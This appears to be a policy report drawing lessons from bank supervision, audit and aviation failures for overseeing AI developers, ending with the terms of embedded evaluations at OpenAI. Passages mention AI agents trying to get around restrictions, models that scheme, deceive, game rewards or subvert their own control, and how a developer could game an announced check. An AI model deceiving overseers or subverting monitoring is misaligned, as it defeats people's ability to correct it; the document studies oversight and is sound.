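In *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied what happened when banks in Germany began using their own models to set capital requirements for loans. The switch happened at different times for different loans, which allowed a comparison within the same economy. The banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they gained more from doing so. A 2014 draft of the paper reports that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models had predicted, and that banks charged higher interest on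 loans made under the new system even though their official risk figures for those loans were lower. The loan officers who set the interest rates seem to have understood the risk better than the reports to regulators implied.

Overseers of AI developers could look for the same kind of contradiction. A safety report might describe a model as reliable while the company's security team requires human approval before the model can change important code. The team's caution might be routine, but an evaluator would have good reason to ask about it. Records that staff produce for their own use are harder to tailor to an overseer, at least until staff learn that the overseer reads them.

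Begley and colleagues' test would be harder to copy. Trading losses occur every day and reveal a bad estimate within months, while a catastrophic AI accident may never happen even if the chance of one was much too high. Developers could still make smaller predictions that overseers could check against later records, such as how often agents will try to get around a restriction in the next quarter. A company that repeatedly underestimated such events would deserve less trust on estimates that nobody can check.

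### Surprise inspections in Italy and Portugal

Inspectors can correct some of this bias. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) studied inspections between 2010 and 2017 of Italy's mutual banks, which are small local lenders. All banks already sent the Bank of Italy monthly reports. For each inspection, a team averaging five people arrived without warning and stayed for about 66 days. The inspectors could see what the reports left out, including loan applications, collateral documents and the bank's emails with borrowers.

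Each year the Bank of Italy exempted about half of the banks from inspection because they had passed a preliminary review. A computer ranked the remaining banks, about 143 of them, mainly by factors such as location and organization. Because staff were limited, inspectors reached only 77 in an average year. Passalacqua and colleagues compared these banks with those that were eligible but not inspected. The selection was not entirely random, but the two groups looked similar beforehand, which makes this one of the most convincing studies of supervision outside a true experiment.

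In the first quarter after an inspection, the banks increased the loans they classified as bad by about 3.6% and the money they set aside for losses by 3.8%, relative to the uninspected banks. These increases occurred because the inspectors made the banks recognize losses they had been slow to report, not because borrowers had suddenly become less able to pay.

Inspected banks also changed how they lent. Their total lending fell by about 2.3% and took seven quarters to recover, but they cut lending only to struggling firms, and their new borrowers were less risky than before. Some directors left, and the banks hired more staff for internal control. Passalacqua and colleagues classed a firm as struggling mainly if inspectors had made a bank reclassify its loans, so a fall in lending to those firms is unsurprising. They report similar results with other definitions, and the change in new lending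 suggests that the banks did more than correct the files inspectors had examined.

The study probably understates the effect of inspections. Of the 438 banks, 384 were inspected at least once during the eight years, so even banks that were not inspected in a given year knew that inspectors might come soon. They may have reported more honestly as a result, but the comparison would miss this because it measures only the effect of an actual visit.

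Portugal's supervisors carried out two special inspection programs that surprised its banks, one of construction and real estate loans in 2012 and another of all sectors in 2013. Bonfim and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, examined whether banks kept refinancing "zombie" firms, which survive only because their lenders keep extending credit. They compared how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter, so a fall in that firm's demand for loans cannot explain any difference between the banks. According to Passalacqua and colleagues, the Portuguese inspections reduced lending to zombie firms. But these were unusual programs aimed at the country's largest banks during a severe downturn, and routine inspections might have had less effect.

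In the Gujarat experiment, doubling inspections at randomly chosen factories barely improved compliance. This can be reconciled with the Italian result if random checks work best when they target doubtful cases and someone is willing to act on the findings. The Bank of Italy chose at random only among banks that had not passed its first review, and it added about seven banks a year for other reasons, such as a whistleblower's tip. In Gujarat, many of the extra visits went to factories that gave the regulator little cause for concern. The Bank of Italy's inspectors could also force a bank to correct its books, whereas Gujarat's regulator rarely acted on any but the worst violations.

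### Advance notice

In Olken's Indonesian experiment, villages stole less because they knew an audit was coming. Banks' response to an announced review was less durable. *Stressed Banks?* examines the European Central Bank's review of the quality of large banks' assets. After the ECB announced the review, the banks due for review cut their holdings of risky securities. After it ended, they bought risky securities again but did not return to riskier lending.

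A village cannot take gravel back out of a finished road, but a bank can rebuild a securities portfolio in days, so an overseer should announce a check when preparing for it would produce lasting improvements and keep it secret when the company could easily reverse them. An AI developer that knew an examiner would review its training records might keep better records, which would remain useful. If it knew which day the examiner would look at its agents' permissions, it could tighten them the day before and loosen them the day after.

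### Information and the power to act

An inspection gives supervisors information, but the bank also learns that its supervisors are watching, and the inspection often ends in orders. Most studies of banks measure the combined effect. The problem is clearest in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, in which Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis compare two kinds of ECB review of commercial property loans.

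The sample covers 81 large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. Inspectors visited 22 of them for up to three months each. Another 15 had a desk-based review, in which supervisors compared the banks' practices from their own offices, and 44 had neither. The outcome measured is the coverage ratio, the money a bank has set aside for losses as a share of its troubled loans.

| | On-site inspection | Desk-based review |
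|---|---|---|
| Average change in coverage ratio, relative to banks with neither | 12 to 14.5 percentage points higher | 0.4 to 3.6 points higher, which could be chance |
| How long the change lasted | At least eight quarters | About two quarters |
| Corrective measures per bank | About 13.5 | About 5 |

The first two rows suggest that visits are much more effective than desk-based reviews. This difference is hard to attribute to information alone, because the inspected banks also received more than twice as many instructions, as the last row shows. Over three-quarters of those instructions concerned matters that directly affect the accounts, such as how to value collateral, compared with 63% after desk-based reviews. Some of the increase may therefore come from banks following these instructions. The ECB also chose banks by risk, not at random, and Jo and colleagues describe their results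 as associations, not definite effects.

Supervisors can sometimes achieve a good deal without a visit by asking precise questions. Brazil's central bank uses software to search banks' data for anomalies and then queries the banks about them. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik) found that this led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and to lend less to weaker firms. A bank cannot easily answer a question about a particular loan with a general description of its procedures. The method needs detailed, standardized data, which AI developers do not yet supply to anyone.

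Reading reports from a distance also appears to deter some manipulation. When the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced this kind of monitoring for some banks, those banks did more earnings management, using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier. Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, estimates that the ratio of their equity's market value to its book value fell by 7%. Shareholders seem to have benefited from having a supervisor watch the managers.

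In two other natural experiments, supervisors' presence fell while the law stayed the same. In one, the federal office that oversaw savings and loan associations in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and examinations declined. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that associations in the district then took more risk than associations elsewhere under the same rules. A property boom and then a collapse in oil prices in Texas complicate the comparison, but the staff did not leave because of anything the associations had done.

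Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied closures of a US bank regulator's field offices. Banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash to shareholders, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area under other regulators. The regulator could still demand the same records and impose the same penalties, so the value of a legal right of access depends on having people close enough to use it. However, the study does not isolate the effect of information, because a bank that sees fewer examiners may also expect fewer penalties.

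No bank study therefore measures how much an overseer would achieve with full access but no power to give orders, which would be the position of outside evaluators who can only report what they find. The fraud data are somewhat encouraging, since journalists and employees uncovered frauds without the power to give a company orders. But their discoveries mattered because they reached regulators, courts, investors and others who could act.

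### How quickly findings go out of date

Even a thorough examination describes a company at only one moment. Cole and Gunther (1998) compared examiners' ratings of American banks with a statistical model that used only the reports the banks filed. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, the model usually predicted the bank's survival better than the rating did. A fresh examination contained information that the reports lacked, but that information soon went out of date as the bank changed.

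Examiners are still needed. Filed figures are useful partly because banks know that an examiner may check them. The statistical model could also be built from data on many past bank failures, whereas AI overseers have no comparable record of disasters. Findings about AI also go out of date sooner, because a company may have replaced the AI model within two quarters of an examination. An overseer with a right to visit once a year would need new test results and incident records between visits to know whether the last findings still applied.

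## Case reports of boards, auditors and supervisors that failed

Statistical studies of boards and banks rarely show who read which report or what that person did next, but official inquiries and sworn testimony can supply these details for a single company. They point to four kinds of failure. An overseer may lack the right to information it needs, have the right but not use it, have the right but be thwarted by the company's concealment, or have the information and not act on it. A new access law could fix the lack of a right, but it might do little about overseers who don't act on what they already know.

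### OpenAI's directors in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days later. Much of the sworn evidence about the dismissal comes from Musk v. OpenAI, which went before a jury in 2026. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, accused OpenAI's leaders of turning to moneymaking without telling him.

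The directors had the formal power to inspect the nonprofit's records and dismiss its chief executive. An individual director's right to see the operating company's records was less clear, and the same is true today for the chair of OpenAI's safety committee.

Several former OpenAI directors testified that they learned little from management. Helen Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She was not surprised, and had come to believe that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role," according to Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for a Musk company, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that ChatGPT had come out without any communication to the board, as reported in The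 Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

Tasha McCauley, a third director, testified to concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she also described Altman misleading the board, in one instance by giving another director a false account of McCauley's intentions about removing Toner. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman did not always tell the truth, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

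The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and reached a milder conclusion. Its lawyers examined 30,000 documents and found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the old one had acted in good faith and that its concerns had not been about product safety, security or finances. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

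These accounts are partly compatible, since a director can object to hearing of a launch from strangers without thinking the product dangerous. But the reporting on the trial also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that the dispute had nothing to do with safety. Neither account is neutral. The former directors' testimony supported a competitor's lawsuit, and OpenAI published its own summary of the review but kept the full report private.

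OpenAI could have told the board about ChatGPT in advance with one email, though this might not have changed the launch. Better access would probably have mattered more a year later, when the board used its power to dismiss Altman but could not persuade the people whose cooperation it needed. Murati had complained about Altman's management, but she still pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, openly backed Altman. If the directors had spent the previous year collecting records and interviewing staff, they could have pointed to specific omissions and would already have done much of the inquiry that WilmerHale found missing. Even then, employees might have sided with Altman.

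It is unclear whether the directors ever formally demanded records. If they did not, they failed to use a right they had. Concealment also played a part if management misled them, as the directors testified.

### JPMorgan and the reports that stopped

The OCC, which supervises national banks, had far stronger rights at JPMorgan. It could examine all of the bank's affairs, had about 65 examiners and related staff on the premises, and carried out roughly 60 targeted examinations a year. Yet in 2012 the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio that the OCC barely knew existed. The press nicknamed one of the traders the "London Whale" because the positions were so large. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by staff of both parties.

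The portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. It belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested $350 billion of surplus deposits. In December 2010 the OCC told the office to document its investment decisions better. Ina Drew, who ran the office, argued with the lead examiner for 45 minutes. Drew's written reply covered one group of investments but not the one containing the derivatives. The OCC did not notice the omission, set no deadline and never checked whether the office had complied.

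During 2011 the portfolio grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion, measured by the face value of the contracts. The bank did not tell the OCC about this growth, but it did report that the office had exceeded its limits on potential losses eight times in six months, sometimes for weeks. In late January 2012 the office's finance chief led examiners to believe that the portfolio would shrink. It tripled to $157 billion over the quarter. The finance chief later said that by "decreases" he had meant only decreases in a regulatory measure of risk.

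Around the same time, some of the OCC's regular information stopped arriving.

| Report | What reached the OCC in early 2012 | What the OCC did |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly management report | No section on the investment office, which had begun a separate report and did not send it | Asked for the new report in April, after press stories about the trades |
| Monthly valuations of the office's assets | Nothing for February or March | Asked on April 13 and received them the same day |
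| Monthly profit and loss | Totals that did not show the portfolio separately | Asked for detail in May |
| Breaches of risk limits | Regular reports, on time | Apparently nothing |

The last row shows the most damaging failure. The office breached its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times between January and April, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that OCC examiners had analyzed the reports or asked what was causing the breaches. The examiners also didn't ask how a new statistical model had halved the office's estimated risk overnight. Even after newspapers revealed the trades on April 6, the OCC accepted the bank's reassurances and considered the matter closed by the end of the month. It learned how serious the problem was in May, a few days before the bank had to announce a $2 billion loss.

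More legal access would have changed little, since the valuations arrived within hours once someone asked for them. The valuations would not have shown the full losses, because the office had understated the quarter's total by $660 million. But the office still recorded losses of about $720 million by the end of March, which should have been enough to start an inquiry.

The OCC's staffing was a bigger problem than its information rights. Its ten-person team for trading activities spent most of its time on the investment bank. No one responsible for the investment office was a derivatives expert until about April, and the OCC did not send its examiners in London who had that expertise. The bank also made it unpleasant to ask for information, which may lead examiners to ask for less. The OCC's lead examiner there recalled executives shouting at examiners and calling them "stupid." Jamie Dimon,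 the chief executive, once withheld the investment bank's daily profit figures from the OCC for several days after leaks that the OCC had not caused.

An overseer of an AI developer could avoid some of this with simple measures. Software can alert the overseer when a monthly report doesn't arrive or is missing a section. A permanent list of every model in use, with its former names, would also help, because AI developers rename and replace models even faster than the investment office renamed and rearranged its portfolios. Those changes were so frequent that the OCC found the portfolios hard to follow, though Drew said the changes were for business reasons.

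### Wirecard and the missing originals

Unlike JPMorgan, which reported wrong figures for a real portfolio, the German payments company Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion that did not exist. It had said that trustees in Asia held the money. Half of its stated revenue did not exist either, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

Wirecard reported revenue that it said came from business conducted through partner firms. Its auditor, EY, therefore had to verify income that never reached Wirecard as cash. EY relied on bank statements and trustees' confirmations that came through channels Wirecard controlled or influenced, according to an anonymous analysis, Forensic Legibility's *Corporate Treasury Verification Failure Through Unconfirmed Trustee Account Balances at Wirecard*. The documents were consistent with one another, but a forger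 who has to make up only one balance can easily make them agree.

After the Financial Times reported allegations about Wirecard's accounts, the company brought in a second accounting firm, KPMG, whose findings appeared as *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020). The NZ Herald reported that KPMG asked for originals but sometimes had to accept screenshots. It never received bank statements proving that about €1 billion had reached one of the trustees, and it could not establish whether the bank confirmations sent to EY were reliable. Banking Day's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* reported that the partner firms would not cooperate fully. Smith, writing for Investing.com, reported that management took months to supply some information and never signed a declaration that it had handed over everything.

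The police later found evidence that Wirecard's head of accounting had forged documents in early 2020 about a €50 million payment, and that both KPMG and EY had received them. The accountant reportedly admitted this forgery but denied any part in the wider fraud.

KPMG did not prove the fraud, but it refused to treat the documents it had as sufficient and said publicly what it had been unable to see. Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts, but KPMG had not seen the evidence that would have settled the question. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) still cited confirmations from partners and trustees. The company's shares fell 26% in a day. Within two months the banks had said that the accounts did not exist, and Wirecard was insolvent.

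Neither firm could compel the trustees or partners to open their records, so the failure was partly due to a lack of information rights. But EY could have asked the banks directly and refused to sign off on the accounts without their replies. A special investigator later concluded that EY should also have checked the payment systems of two supposed partners during its 2018 audit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. EY said it had not received the investigator's latest report and could not comment on it. Direct checks would probably have exposed the fraud much earlier.

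The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to report material limits on their access to AI developers. The fall in Wirecard's share price shows that such a report can have serious consequences even when the auditor has proved nothing. The price fell because investors could sell their shares. If an AI developer's owners were not concerned by such a report, a regulator would have to impose consequences instead.

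### Boeing's delegated checks

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe. It could demand evidence from Boeing, but it delegated much of the checking to authorized representatives, Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

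Some of the most important information never reached the FAA. In 2012, during early development, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS and concluded that such a delay could be "catastrophic," according to Fortune (2020). Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. House investigators said the result was a strong reason to require disclosure, which suggests that no rule had clearly obliged Boeing to report it.

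In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings. The representative did not report these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. Business Jet Traveler reports that investigators documented several cases of representatives failing to disclose safety information to the FAA.

So someone formally acting for the regulator knew about the problem, but that person worked for Boeing, under managers who wanted to deliver aircraft. The FAA had enough power to obtain documents, but it needed its representatives to send their objections straight to the agency, with protection against retaliation. It also needed enough engineers of its own to recognize which test results to ask for.

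Delegating oversight to a company is attractive where the company employs most of the experts, as in AI. The Federal Reserve's new practice of relying on banks' internal auditors has a similar weakness, although those auditors at least report to the board. Outside verifiers whom the developer pays would be only somewhat more independent than Boeing's representatives.

FAA managers also overruled the agency's own technical specialists "at the behest of Boeing," in the words quoted by Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The known disputes concerned other parts of Boeing's aircraft, such as the rudder cables, so they are better evidence of the agency's deference than of the cause of the crashes. Still, they make it less certain that the FAA would have insisted on a redesign if it had learned of the slow response in 2012.

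Democratic staff wrote the investigation's final report. The House Transportation Committee's summary of it, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blames Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA."

### Silicon Valley Bank and the unfinished repairs

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew a lot about its problems before it failed on March 10, 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, three times the average for similar banks. The bank held long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, and much of its funding came from large deposits that federal insurance did not fully cover. When depositors lost confidence, they withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

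The Federal Reserve published an unusually detailed chronology of its own supervision.

| Date | What supervisors knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Noted weaknesses in the management of interest rate risk in three yearly examinations, but issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals |
| Late 2021 | Considered downgrading the bank's governance, but decided they lacked enough support |
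| May 2022 | Found the board, risk management and internal audit ineffective |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank and began planning an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on the modeling of interest rate risk |
| December 1, 2022 | Told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that selling securities to pay them could cause material losses |
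| March 10, 2023 | The enforcement agreement was still a draft |

The liquidity findings came sixteen months before the bank failed, and the December memo described the danger fairly accurately three months before the failure. Supervisors did not fully grasp how vulnerable the bank was, but they already had this information, so more access would have made very little difference.

The directors were worse informed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the full board did not receive adequate information from management about the bank's risks and did not hold management accountable. But by mid-2022 supervisors had told the directors directly that their oversight was ineffective, so lack of information is a weaker excuse for their conduct in the bank's last eight months.

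Investigators disagree about why the supervisors were slow. The Federal Reserve's reviewers partly blame a change in policy after 2018. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021 supervisors warned the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about information technology, then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The reviewers also criticize a culture of waiting for consensus. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but supervisors did not devote more hours to it until it crossed the threshold for stricter supervision in February 2021. They planned and staffed the new team only afterward, partly because policymakers did not want them to apply the stricter standards early.

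A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that supervisors had been assertive about the wrong things, concentrating on processes rather than material risks. The open findings give this some support. About half concerned information technology, data or outside vendors, six concerned liquidity, and only one specifically concerned interest rate risk.

These explanations lead to different reforms. If supervisors needed too much proof, they should be allowed to act earlier on weaker evidence. If they spent their effort on paperwork, they should concentrate on material risks, as the Federal Reserve now tells its staff to do. Both explanations can be true, because a supervisor can collect too much proof of minor problems and too little of major ones. An AI regulator could easily do the same by pursuing gaps in a developer's safety framework without examining the permissions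 of the developer's AI agents.

The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a new inquiry into the failures and describes the first one as internal, expedited and limited in scope. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) calls the first review thorough and asks the Federal Reserve's inspector general whether the new one is a waste of government money.

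### Sorting the failures

Most of these cases involve more than one kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | Where it occurred | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No right to the information | Wirecard: the auditors could not compel trustees and partner firms to open their records | A right to get records directly from third parties, or a refusal to sign without them |
| A right not used | JPMorgan: examiners did not ask for missing reports. Boeing: the FAA left checks to company staff. Possibly OpenAI | Fixed reports, alarms when one is missing, and enough expert staff |
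| A right defeated by concealment | Wirecard: forged documents. JPMorgan: understated losses. OpenAI, if the directors' testimony is right | Evidence from several independent sources, private interviews and penalties for deception |
| Information held but not acted on | Silicon Valley Bank: findings without timely repairs. JPMorgan: hundreds of reported breaches | Deadlines, a named official responsible for each warning, and penalties that increase with delay |

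The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Boeing's silence about the slow pilot response could count as concealment, or as a predictable result of the regulator no longer doing its own checks. Blue Bell's directors belong in the second row because they could have read the listeria results but had no reason to ask for them. A company's own staff can also fail in the fourth way, as OpenAI's did with the alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

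The first row has only one entry because the overseers in these cases already had strong information rights, which legislatures had granted them long before, often after earlier scandals. The OCC, for example, was legally entitled to receive JPMorgan's risk reports but failed to read them. California officials have no comparable right to an AI developer's monitoring logs, so they start in a position like the one in the first row. The single entry therefore doesn't show that AI overseers need new rights less than they need diligence.

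But the fourth row suggests that access alone is not enough. An AI law could give a regulator every developer's logs and still leave it unable to decide when a finding justifies delaying a model. It would be sensible for the law to settle that in advance, for example by requiring developers to restrict a model automatically if they miss the deadline for repairing a serious fault. The regulator would then have to justify lifting the restriction rather than imposing it.

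### Hindsight and the missing successes

The Senate inquiry into JPMorgan had the benefit of hindsight. It collected nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, and could search them for one portfolio, whereas the OCC's examiners had to watch the entire bank. The examiners later found occasional references to a "core credit portfolio" in material they had already received, but one of the main examiners for the investment office did not know the term. The breaches of risk limits are harder to excuse, because risk limits exist so that people know where to look without hindsight.

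Inquiries also concentrate on disasters. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failed banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not made the banks address them in time. The Federal Reserve cited this finding after Silicon Valley Bank repeated the pattern. Yet the pattern would appear even if supervision usually worked. In a hypothetical case, examiners find serious weaknesses at 500 banks and get 480 to fix them, and the other 20 fail. Inquiries into those 20 would always find that examiners had known about the weaknesses and not done enough, although they had succeeded at 96% of the banks. The real proportion is unknown because hardly anyone investigates a bank that did not collapse.

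The same problem affects the warning signs. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings, while similar banks had about ten each, and most of those survived. A reader cannot judge how alarmed a supervisor should have been without knowing how many banks have had 31 findings and recovered.

It is also uncertain whether any single change would have prevented these failures. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought that stricter requirements would have made Silicon Valley Bank more resilient but might not have saved it. Even if the FAA had seen the 2012 test result, it might have accepted Boeing's reassurances. Such judgments are more reliable when the missing step was simple and its result nearly certain, such as asking the banks whether Wirecard's accounts existed.

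Better evidence would come from pairs of similar companies, one that failed and one that recovered after a comparable warning. Bank supervisors have the files for such a study, but nearly all of those files are confidential, so outside researchers can't use them. An AI regulator could avoid this problem from the start by publishing, after a delay of perhaps two years, what problems its examiners found at each developer and how quickly the developer fixed them, whether or not a failure followed.

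## The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. No American law now in force entitles outside evaluators to inspect an AI company, so embedded evaluators depend on what the company will agree to. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for such work with four organizations.

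### From the pledges to the contracts

Outside testers used to focus on models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things, but they did not examine the company that would use the model.

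METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of single releases. Each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes as it works. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report, so a company could let METR see a problem and still keep it from everyone else.

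The companies promised more in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the field. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged employee-level access, meaning the same access as a company's own staff doing comparable risk work. On September 12, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedding outside organizations.

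Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treated these commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. It also warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

The AI Evaluator Forum responded to the pledges on September 18 with its open letter, which sets five minimum conditions.

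1. Evaluators must be independent. They keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on their findings. AI companies do not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
2. Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and be able to reach the board directly. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
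4. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits. Evaluators also need funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, as one way to write such terms down, and mentions early uses of it by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Several signatories work for organizations that do such evaluations, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. They would benefit from deeper access and safer funding. But the first condition also restricts evaluators, and many signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have no obvious stake in evaluation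 contracts.

OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and fears that the company is retreating from it. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to choose any.

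Less information is available about the terms at companies other than OpenAI. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have published agreements comparable to OpenAI's.

### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest account of its terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December. They will mainly assess OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model deceives or manipulates people or games its rewards. This is a narrower job than assessing the models themselves.

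Transluce's evaluators can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that exists only inside the company, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can review selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

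OpenAI decides whether the evaluators may see anything else. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the answers affected its conclusions. Readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. But Transluce can only request what it knows about. If OpenAI ran thirty alignment evaluations and offered twelve for review, Transluce might never ask about the other eighteen. A right to a complete list of tests would largely solve this problem.

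Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information." Since almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, that wording could cover nearly any evidence. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The published terms don't specify who makes the final decision on a disputed redaction.

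The other exception is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. OpenAI is reasonably concerned that such results could reveal what it is about to release. But outsiders know least about these models. If OpenAI's tests worked well on the released models and badly on the internal one, the public report could describe only the good results, and a reader might take them as evidence about OpenAI's testing in general.

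Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the best feature of the agreement, because the report will reach the committee without management condensing it. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after first raising it with OpenAI's executives. The published terms do not provide for any regulator to receive the unredacted findings.

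### What Apollo may see and repeat

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer and more ambitious assessment. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion," meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, divides the work into four claims for Apollo to assess:

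- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Writing the assessment as a set of claims makes it harder for either side to publish something vague. But the first three claims are that something did not happen, so supporting them requires a wide search. One clear counterexample would refute any of them, but a narrow search that finds none is only weak evidence that they are true.

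The table compares Apollo's terms with Transluce's.

| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months |
| Models and records | A handful of models, one or more internal-only; raw reasoning; selected evaluations; transcripts; safety case documents | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; training data; evaluation results; records of interventions in training; monitoring systems and flagged behavior |
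| Staff | An OpenAI contact; the published terms mention no interviews | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Internal messages | No access to Slack, where staff talk to one another | No access to Slack |
| Further requests | OpenAI decides; Transluce publishes the refusals | Apollo can ask to speak to more employees |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing and facilities | Unclear |
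| Redaction | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Unreleased models | No public results on internal-only models | Two public reports, one of which will cover internal deployment |
| Route to the board | Unredacted findings and direct access to the committee | OpenAI's general protocol for oversight and disputes |

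Apollo has a better rule on redaction, under which OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence for a conclusion, which may leave readers with little reason to believe it. Apollo has therefore secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. KPMG did much the same at Wirecard when it listed the records it could not obtain.

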